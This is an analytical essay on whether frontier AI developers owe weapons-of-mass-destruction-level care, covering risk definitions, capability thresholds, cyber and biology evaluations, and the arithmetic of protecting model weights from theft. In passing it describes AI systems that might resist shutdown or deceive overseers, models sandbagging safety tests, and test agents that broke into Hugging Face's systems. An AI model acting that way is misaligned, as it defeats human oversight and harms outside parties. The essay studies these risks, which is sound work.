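# Treating advanced AI as a weapon of mass destruction: what it would require of developers

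## What it means to put AI in the same class as weapons of mass destruction

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, along with devices that scatter radioactive material. Over the past few years, some officials, researchers and AI executives have begun to put the most capable AI systems in the same class, or to predict that they will soon belong there, mostly to convey alarm. Taken literally, the comparison has practical implications, because a company that handles plutonium or anthrax must follow detailed rules about guards, inventories, staff vetting and inspection. Frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, write most of their safety rules themselves. What would these companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have to do if their managers believed the comparison?

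### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

The usual international definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments had to settle which weapons lay outside its remit. The definition, reprinted in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), lists "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons" and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others on the list. Franklin Lindsay, a US adviser, proposed a definition without a list, according to TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*. It covered any invention that could kill and destroy "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake".

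American criminal law defines the term differently. Section 2332a of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to do so. It covers toxic chemical weapons, weapons involving a biological agent or toxin, weapons that release dangerous radiation, and any "destructive device". Section 921 defines that last term to include explosive bombs, grenades, mines, and rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, so a single hand grenade counts as a weapon of mass destruction under federal law. Prosecutors used section 2332a against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber, whose weapon was a pressure cooker packed with explosive.

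The American definition is both too broad and too narrow for AI. It sets no minimum scale, so a grenade qualifies, but it doesn't cover software, so a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals would not. It also punishes use without placing a duty of care on owners. The UN definition is based on the size of the effect, so it can in principle cover something nobody had thought of in 1948. The rules for plutonium and anthrax apply long before anyone makes a weapon of them, so it matters less than it seems if a general-purpose AI model, like a chemistry department, isn't strictly a "weapon". The useful question is whether a model is WMD-class, meaning able to cause or enable harm on the scale of a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon.

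### Who draws the comparison

On 30 June 2026 the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said in Washington that one could fairly describe the capabilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He said this description came out of conversations with the president's national security and economic advisers. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* reports much the same remark from the stage. Ratcliffe went on to say that the CIA could not wait for a "risk-free approach" and had to move fast. Buying a new technology had once taken the agency up to 24 months, plus at least nine for a security assessment, and it now aims to complete most purchases within six. He mentioned adversaries who try to steal American advances, but he asked developers for no safeguards. The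 nuclear comparison can evidently be used to argue for acquiring the technology quickly as well as for securing it.

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote *Defense in Depth* for the US State Department, though according to its title page the views are their own and not the government's. They worked for Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI. TIME reported that the contract was worth $250,000 and that the report was 247 pages long. They spoke with more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at frontier developers. As VentureBeat reported, they warned of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" risks and called for interim safeguards at developers, a government observatory for AI threats, controls on the supply of AI hardware and, later, a regulatory agency backed by a liability law. In early 2024 no AI system could carry out in full the attacks they had in mind,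 such as finding unknown software flaws and exploiting them unaided, so they based their case on early signs and the trend.

Executives use the comparison too, though not always about models. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened AI chips to nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). He was arguing against selling the chips to China, which is a point about exporting scarce hardware and has little bearing on what Anthropic should do with its own models.

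### Three different claims

People who compare AI to weapons of mass destruction may be making any of three claims, and each implies different precautions.

The most common claim is about uplift: a model can help people make weapons of mass destruction. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine or a textbook. Amodei gives the reasoning in an essay that Noah Smith, an economics writer, quotes at length in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability. So far the people with the motive have mostly lacked the ability, since building a biological weapon takes years of training, and people with that training seldom want to build one. A model that supplies the expertise removes the protection this mismatch gave. If that is the danger, the developer's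 main task is to control who may ask the model what, and to keep copies of it from people who would misuse it.

In a claim about direct harm, the model itself is the means of attack, for instance when it breaks into the computers that run a power grid. Smith thinks this claim became serious once there were reliable agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, because an agent can do what a chatbot could only tell a criminal how to do. His example shows how the two claims overlap. An angry teenager who has learned no biology tells an agent to design a lethal virus and to find a laboratory that will make it and post it to him.

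Another claimed risk is loss of control, in which a model causes such harm without anyone telling it to. Harris and his colleagues argued that a system with very general abilities might resist being switched off, or deceive the people in charge of it, because doing so would help it achieve almost any goal. Checking customers' identities would not help, since the danger would exist even if only the developer's own staff used the model.

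Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A model may teach virology very well and show no tendency to act on its own. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. That is relevant to uplift and direct harm, but not to loss of control. A Senate framework from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as separate hazards.

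The distinction also helps clarify the best-known denial. On 14 September 2026 President Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, as The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) reported. In another post he mocked the idea of robots marching into cities. He compared the fears to warnings about climate change and rejected calls for guardrails, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he called himself a sufficient guardrail. "All other things bad" is broad, but the danger he described was loss of control. He did not address whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, although his own CIA director had spoken of digital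 nuclear weapons just eleven weeks earlier.

### What a developer holds

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help or knowledge, and the developer cannot monitor that use or stop it by closing an account. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border in quantity, whereas a digital model can cross without any such visible sign.

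Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Edouard Harris of Gladstone told VentureBeat that these open weights have a real benefit for safety research, because outsiders can study and adapt the models. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model, or train it a little more for their own purposes, which can include removing its refusals. If someone turns a published model into a weapon, Harris said, "you can't take it back — you just take the damage".

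Developers also run models they have not released. During this internal deployment, a model may write the company's code or conduct its research for months before any customer sees it. Rules that take effect on the day of release would not cover that period, even though thieves can already copy the weights and, if the loss-of-control claim is right, the model can already do harm. A nuclear plant's obligations begin when the fuel arrives, before the plant sells any electricity.

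### How governments control the existing weapons

Nuclear controls focus on material because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to produce. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. These safeguards are meant to detect in time if a state diverts enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at eight kilograms for plutonium. Each state is itself responsible for preventing theft. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants, many of them privately owned. It also sets a design basis threat, which describes the attacker a site must be able to defeat, and the operator has to pay for guards and barriers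 to match.

Counting is a poor way to control pathogens, because they multiply, occur in nature and have ordinary uses in medicine. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but set up no inspectorate, so the enforceable controls are national. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture keep a list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers. The FBI screens each person who will have access, and inspectors visit the site. Congress created this system after an Ohio man bought plague bacteria by mail order in 1995, and expanded it after the anthrax letters of 2001.

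Chemical weapons have the strongest international regime. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, must destroy their stocks and open their chemical industry to inspection, including private plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which has 193 member states, carries out the inspections. In March 2026 it reported that AI tools already help chemists find ways to make a compound with less expertise than before. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the organisation still cannot require an AI company to hand over its test results, or even to consult the organisation before releasing a model. Anthropic and OpenAI instead hire their own weapons specialists, who answer to the company.

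### The argument for a duty

Nobody has to believe that a model is just like a warhead to think that its developer owes something like the care these regimes demand. The argument needs only this much:

1. Some AI models are WMD-class, or soon will be.
2. Whoever holds a capability of that class owes protection in proportion to its danger.
3. Private ownership does not lessen the duty.
4. So developers that hold such models owe that protection.

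The premise about danger draws the most criticism. Any one of the three claims is enough to support it, so a critic has to reject all three, and Trump's September posts disputed only loss of control. A more careful doubt concerns timing. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who takes the nuclear comparison very seriously, considers it obvious that present models do not rival the US military, in a passage quoted by Noahpinion. But it would be enough for a model to help one person start an epidemic, which is a much lower bar than rivalling an army. Testing is needed to determine whether a given model can do that.

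Few people openly deny that protection should grow with danger, though some act as if other things mattered more. Smith offers cars as a hard case for this principle. A driver can kill a crowd, yet the public may own cars because controlling them like guns would devastate the economy. Cars show that large benefits can justify wide access, but the duty of care remains, since drivers need licences and manufacturers must meet crash standards. The worst that one driver can do also falls far short of a plague. Smith suspects that governments don't regulate AI agents as weapons simply because no one has yet used them that way. Airliners also looked harmless before the attacks of September 2001. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One can agree and still hold that protection should be proportional to danger, because that protection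 need not be modelled on nuclear controls.

Critics attacked the ownership premise from two directions early in 2026, when Anthropic insisted on contractual limits to what the US Department of War could do with its models and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Thompson thought the premise far too mild. He wrote that if a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy that company (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Smith agreed, arguing that a state must keep its monopoly on force. An essay from the investment firm a16z makes the point with a thought experiment about a corporation called McBombalds, which keeps its own nuclear arsenal and assures everyone that its executives can be trusted. These writers think a company's promise to guard such a technology well does not settle whether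 the company may keep it.

Dean Ball, whom Smith also quotes, saw the danger in the government's conduct instead. He conceded that the military should probably not accept such terms from a supplier, but he thought it should respond by canceling the contract, and that threatening to ruin the company was an attack on private property. His objection concerns how a government may enforce its wishes, and doesn't address what a developer owes.

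American nuclear history suggests that there are options between a government monopoly and unrestricted private ownership. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on fissile material. In 1954 it let private companies run reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel, provided they guarded it. Private bombs stayed illegal. It is far from clear whether a WMD-class model should be treated like the fuel or like a bomb, since the same file can serve as both a research tool and a weapon.

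A developer may also accept every premise and still be unwilling to act alone. Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures fell short. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told an interviewer that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Sofi recounts. This argument about what one company's restraint achieves is stronger against pausing development than against protecting models from theft, because a rival's progress does not make a stolen model any less dangerous at the time of the theft.

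### If the danger is only probable

A developer will often be unsure whether a model is WMD-class. This uncertainty weakens the duty to safeguard the model but doesn't remove it. Let *p* be the probability that the model is WMD-class, *L* the loss if such a model gets into the wrong hands, and *d* the amount by which a safeguard lowers the chance of that happening. The safeguard is then worth up to *p* × *d* × *L*. If *p* is one in ten, the loss would be a million lives, and better security cuts the chance of theft by one percentage point, the security saves an expected 1,000 lives. If *p* is only one in a thousand, it still saves an expected ten.

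In this kind of calculation, a large enough *L* would justify any precaution against any rumour, so *p* has to be based on some evidence. The calculation should also include the drawbacks of precautions. If the models can speed up the search for cures, for example, restricting them could make sick people wait longer for treatment.

Uncertainty about what a model can do changes the order of a developer's duties as well as their weight. Testing comes first, because a developer that declines to test its model cannot use ignorance as an excuse. Irreversible steps need a stronger justification than reversible ones, since a developer can relax its controls on a model that proves harmless but can never recall open weights. The older regimes offer limited guidance here. Regulators know what plutonium does but are unsure whether anyone will try to steal it. With a new AI model, the hazard itself is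 uncertain, and the weights are worth stealing before the tests are finished.

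## Deciding when a model is dangerous enough

People who guard nuclear and biological materials classify the danger before they choose security measures, but the two fields do it differently. The nuclear field goes by weight. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb and calls this a "significant quantity". For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. These numbers are partly a convention. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, the agency's figure allows for losses in manufacture, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could manage with much less. Still, a rough number that everybody uses is very useful, because an inspector can compare the measured weight with the records and know whether a discrepancy matters. The agency also tries to detect a missing significant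 quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, since a state could turn the metal into bomb parts in weeks.

Because pathogens multiply, microbiologists grade laboratory work by four biosafety levels rather than by quantity. At level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that don't make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets to handle agents such as Marburg virus, which kills many of the people it infects and has no approved treatment. The level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe, so somebody has to judge what could go wrong with a particular agent in a particular experiment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American guidance let laboratories run routine tests on patients' samples at level 2 but called for level 3 when they grew the virus.

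AI developers' thresholds are much more like biosafety levels than like limits set in kilograms, and Anthropic acknowledged the influence in 2023 when it named its own scale "AI Safety Levels". But developers have weaker evidence for assigning a level. Doctors had seen Marburg virus kill people before anyone assigned it to biosafety level 4, whereas a developer has to grade a new model before it has any record.

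### How a developer sets a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains in some detail how the company turns a general fear into such a promise.

Developers begin with a threat model, a plausible account of who could do what harm with the model's help. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a causal path from the AI to the harm, and tests must be able to track the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning the attacker could not have caused it with the tools available in 2021. And it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

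The dangers OpenAI tracks most closely are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Although the director of the CIA speaks of digital nuclear weapons, OpenAI keeps actual nuclear and radiological weapons on a separate list for further research. It would decide on extra safeguards for them together with US officials, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The lower priority makes some sense because a country trying to build a nuclear weapon mainly lacks fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply.

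Developers then test the model. The quicker tests run automatically, such as question sets on virology or collections of known software flaws. In slower ones, experts mark the model's long answers or researchers watch people work with it. Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools and many attempts, and by switching off its refusals. Otherwise they may record only that the model declined to answer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a commitment to bring out full ability in seven of the 12 safety policies that developers had published, and capability thresholds in nine. OpenAI lists a further problem, "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI's policy is to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a pessimistic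 upper bound on the model's ability.

Deciding whether a model is dangerous enough requires human judgement as well as test scores. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The protections OpenAI must apply depend on which of two levels a model has reached. A "High" model significantly increases an existing kind of danger, and OpenAI must secure it during development and add safeguards against misuse before release. A "Critical" model creates an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it. This requirement also covers internal deployment, which rules that apply only at release would miss.

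A developer may agree that a model has crossed a threshold and could do enormous harm, and still sell it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' frameworks as a two-stage process. Developers first ask whether the model has the dangerous ability. If it does, they add safeguards and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The thresholds compared

OpenAI still used its April 2025 wording when it assessed a new model in September 2026. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind thresholds below were in force when METR compared the policies in December 2025. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

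| Developer | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes novel attacks from a bare goal |
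| Anthropic | CBRN-3: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. CBRN-4: substantially improves the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | An ability to investigate, with no formal threshold |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Cyber uplift level 1: the same test for high-impact attacks |

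OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all worry about amateurs with some scientific training, but they differ more in what they measure. OpenAI and Anthropic describe what a person could do, while DeepMind describes how much extra harm to expect, which requires estimating how many people would try. DeepMind's measure is closer to what matters, but nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a biological attack if it became easier.

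Whether a model counts as dangerous also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. But Meta's policy, as quoted by METR, sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Under that wording, a second model as dangerous as one already on the market might not count, because an attacker could use the first. A company that took the comparison with weapons of mass destruction seriously would have to prefer a fixed baseline, since eight kilograms of plutonium is a significant quantity regardless of how much others already have.

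None of these policies quantifies "meaningful", "significantly" or "substantially". California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds. A federal hazard scale is only a proposal.

### The first model at the critical level

OpenAI used its highest label for the first time on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model then in development. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3. Both companies treated uncertainty as a reason to act, as a careful laboratory does with an unidentified pathogen.

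According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the doubt had gone by 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 severe flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both.

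The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's published examples are a browser and an operating system. These arguably meet the threshold, even though there are only two, because both kinds of software run on a vast number of machines. A company that is unsure should err towards the higher label.

The consequences are harder to assess. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company had already paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks that summer, after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held some larger runs back for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Four days later it declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release, partly because Astra had refused 91.5% of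 requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI delayed a flagship product, which costs money, but it also wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. The operator of a plutonium plant, by contrast, has no say in how much plutonium counts as significant. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

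OpenAI's scale also has no level above Critical, so the company gave the same label to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although that model attacks networks faster and more cheaply. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this problem by calling for at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, as METR notes.

### The UK's cyber-range test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, published outside evidence on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a model plays the attacker. In AISI's earlier ranges the designers had planted a weak route for the model to find, but this time they planted none and followed good defensive practice throughout. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest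 cyber test in five hours* that the work took five months, that the security firm SpecterOps helped, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin gives the median time and cost of a successful run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

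Twelve runs are plenty for a result this lopsided. A model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all 12 less than 5% of the time.

The test conditions need more thought than the sample size. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. This is still the right way to test when classifying a danger, because a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards anyway. A pathogen's biosafety level likewise doesn't depend on how securely it is stored. The absence of active defenders is a bigger limitation. Many companies employ people to watch for intruders, and a 15-hour attack would give them some time to notice. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, which made the task easier by an unknown amount. AISI nevertheless concluded that its results support OpenAI's "Critical"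 rating for both models.

A model can evidently reach a developer's highest danger level and still have room to improve. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports results on challenges that required finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" class, the hardest. The difficulty labels are only a loose guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones.

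### Can a novice do more with AI?

Cyber tests have the great advantage that the model does the whole task itself and can repeat it for a few hundred dollars. In biology, the thresholds concern what a person could do with the model's help, so the obvious test is an uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group the AI, and compare how many in each succeed at harmless tasks that require similar skills to dangerous ones.

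Access to a model has made a large difference in written exercises. In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored an average of 63% on a planning task, while those with only the internet scored 25%. But someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out, because much laboratory work depends on manual skill.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. It recruited 153 novices and compared those who could use AI models with those who had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the internet-only group completed the full series of tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. The trial was far too small to show that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory.

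Suppose that 2% of novices succeed without AI and that AI doubles the rate to 4%. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.04, the formula gives about 1,140 people per group, or nearly 2,300 in all. If a model doubled the number of people able to do the work, a trial with 100 people per group would have only about a 13% chance of detecting it, and the result would usually be "no significant difference".

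By the same arithmetic, a standard 95% interval for the difference between Active Site's groups runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better, which would mean AI had nearly doubled the success rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's.

Researchers can get more out of a trial by measuring single steps at which many people succeed. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 people per group, a third of the number above, but someone then has to estimate what better performance on each step implies for the whole job. A developer could also state beforehand how large an effect would be unacceptable and keep recruiting until the trial can rule it out. That would put the burden of proof on the company that wants to treat its model as harmless, as the weapons comparison implies it should. It would also be slow,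 and the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time a trial with 2,300 volunteers had finished.

For now, the evidence about dangerous biological ability is much weaker than the evidence about dangerous cyber ability, so the decision depends more on expert judgement.

### Lone actors and pandemic viruses

Even a very large trial covers only the threats its designers chose to test, and Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, think developers have chosen too narrowly. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson is a biosecurity specialist. They say safety work focuses on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and organised groups. They also argue that a test about pandemic viruses can't stand in for tests of other weapons. Making nerve agents such as sarin, improvised explosives,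 or toxins that don't spread from person to person involves entirely different steps from making a virus. Some companies publish results on pandemics but give no details on chemical or explosive attacks.

A footnote in OpenAI's framework explains this order of priorities. OpenAI intends to build safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but it tests biology first because the potential harm is greater, and it uses those results as indicators for the combined category. It is right about the severity, since a contagious virus can spread from the people first exposed to millions of others, which sarin cannot do. That justifies testing biology first, but it doesn't show that a model's biology score is a good guide to its abilities in chemistry. Hersman and Nelson are more convincing on this point, and OpenAI could address the problem fairly cheaply by running separate chemical tests.

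Hersman and Nelson's complaint about explosives is weaker if the subject is weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and few improvised bombs come near that. Hersman and Nelson partly answer this by arguing that someone exploring a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. That is a good reason to watch for such users, but a weak reason to give the model a higher danger level.

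The developers' written policies cover more than lone actors, despite what the criticism suggests. Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold concerns state programmes, and Meta's policy includes well-resourced groups of skilled people. There is also a decent argument for starting with novices. A state weapons programme already has experts, so a model adds less to what it can do, while a very large number of amateurs might gain a new ability. Practicality probably matters too, since a company can recruit students to stand in for amateur terrorists but can't recruit a hostile weapons programme, and doesn't know what such programmes find difficult.

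Hersman and Nelson say that AI companies lack the classified intelligence to understand the threats, while governments lack the companies' knowledge of their models and their data on suspicious users. They propose joint teams with security clearances. Without something similar, developers will keep basing their tests on the attackers they can most easily imagine.

### Why the result does not last

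Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and inspectors can weigh it again and get the same answer, but they have no equivalent measurement for an AI model. The size of a model's file is a poor guide to what the model can do, and its measured ability depends on how hard the testers try.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows how much an assessment of a model's danger can depend on which version and benchmarks are used. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Some outsiders replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single index and found that two versions of Mythos had been in circulation. The early version was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners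 was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), with a wide 90% interval of three to 13 months. Several older benchmarks didn't show the gap because both models scored close to the maximum.

Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence on it was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same ones with that much money behind them. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So it isn't clear whether the rise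 reflected a more dangerous model or a bigger budget. The difference matters to a developer setting a threshold, because if an older model could have found the same flaws with more money, it was more dangerous than its tests had shown.

The tests themselves also become outdated quickly. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models beat it the first time they were tested on it. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

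Testing a model can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. To find out whether a model can break into computers, a tester has to let it try, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium without risking a nuclear explosion. High-level biosafety laboratories are a better precedent than nuclear inspection because they contain an experiment before anyone knows how it will turn out.

A developer has to treat each danger grade as provisional and repeat the tests when the model gets new tools, when users discover better ways to prompt it, or when the cost of running it falls. It should also guard an untested model as if it might belong at the next level up. If a later test raises the grade, the developer can restrict its own copy immediately, but anyone who has already taken the weights will have the more dangerous model too.

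## Protecting model weights from theft

Security at a nuclear site begins with a description of the attacker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's description, called the design basis threat, is of well-trained people who are willing to kill and to die. They may carry automatic weapons, drive a vehicle bomb, hack into the site's computers and have help from an employee. The exact numbers are secret, but plant operators know them and must be ready for them. About every three years, a mock attack force tests the guards at each nuclear power plant while the commission's inspectors watch.

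A developer needs a similar description for its weights, because it can't tell whether its defences are good enough until it has decided whom they should stop. Keeping out a teenager with a downloaded hacking tool costs far less than keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

### Detection, delay and response

Engineers who design nuclear security divide the job into detection, delay and response. Sensors raise the alarm, barriers slow the thief down, and guards come to stop the theft. The defence works only if

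*D* > *A* + *R*

where *D* is the time the thief still needs after the alarm goes off, *A* is the time staff take to confirm that the alarm is real, and *R* is the time the guards take to arrive.

Suppose a thief needs two minutes to get over a fence, eight to cut into a vault and three to leave with the plutonium, and that guards need seven minutes to respond. If a sensor on the fence goes off as the thief starts to climb, the thief has 13 minutes of work left and the guards arrive in time. If the only sensor is inside the vault, the thief needs just three more minutes and gets away, even though the fence and vault are equally strong. Delay before the alarm does nothing to stop the theft, because a thief nobody has noticed can take as long as necessary.

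For model weights, detection means logging every access and looking for unusual traffic. Delay comes from encryption, separate networks and limits on how fast data can leave. It is the hardest of the three to provide, because an unprotected file copies as fast as the connection allows. Response means cutting the connection and cancelling the credentials the thief is using, which software can do in less than a second. Confirming that an alarm is real may take much longer, because a large transfer of weights between two data centres could be routine.

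### How long a copy takes

The time it takes to copy a model is

*t* = 8*S* / *B*

where *S* is the size of the file in bytes, *B* is the speed of the connection in bits per second, and the 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. Take a model of 2 terabytes, or two trillion bytes. At 10 gigabits a second, an unremarkable speed inside a data centre, the whole model leaves in about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 185 days.

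If the transfer took 27 minutes, staff would have that long to notice it, rule out an innocent explanation and cut the link, possibly at night. If it took 185 days, checking the traffic weekly would be enough. A limit enforced by hardware is the closest equivalent to a thick vault wall, because it holds even when the thief has taken over the software or escaped notice.

The thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights. Developers often do this themselves to save memory, storing each number less precisely, and the model usually loses only a little ability. A file a quarter of the size would take about 46 days to steal, and the model may still be close to the frontier by then. A developer therefore has to base the limit on the compressed size and on how long the model will stay dangerous.

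The limit also slows legitimate traffic. At about 4.5 bytes per token (a word or part of a word), one megabit a second carries about 28,000 tokens a second, or about 550 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. That would suit a research team. A service writing a million answers at once needs about 1.8 gigabits a second, and a thief who could use all that capacity could copy the uncompressed model in two and a half hours. A thief who used only 1% of it to avoid detection would need about ten days.

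Some routes bypass the limit on outgoing data. An employee could carry out 2 terabytes on a pocket-sized drive, or a thief might find a forgotten copy on a less protected machine. A rival can also train its own model on the answers the developer sells, a technique known as distillation. The most valuable research know-how may fit in a few lines of code, which is too little data for the limit to stop. The limit also does not prevent anyone from tampering with the model where it is.

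### RAND's five levels

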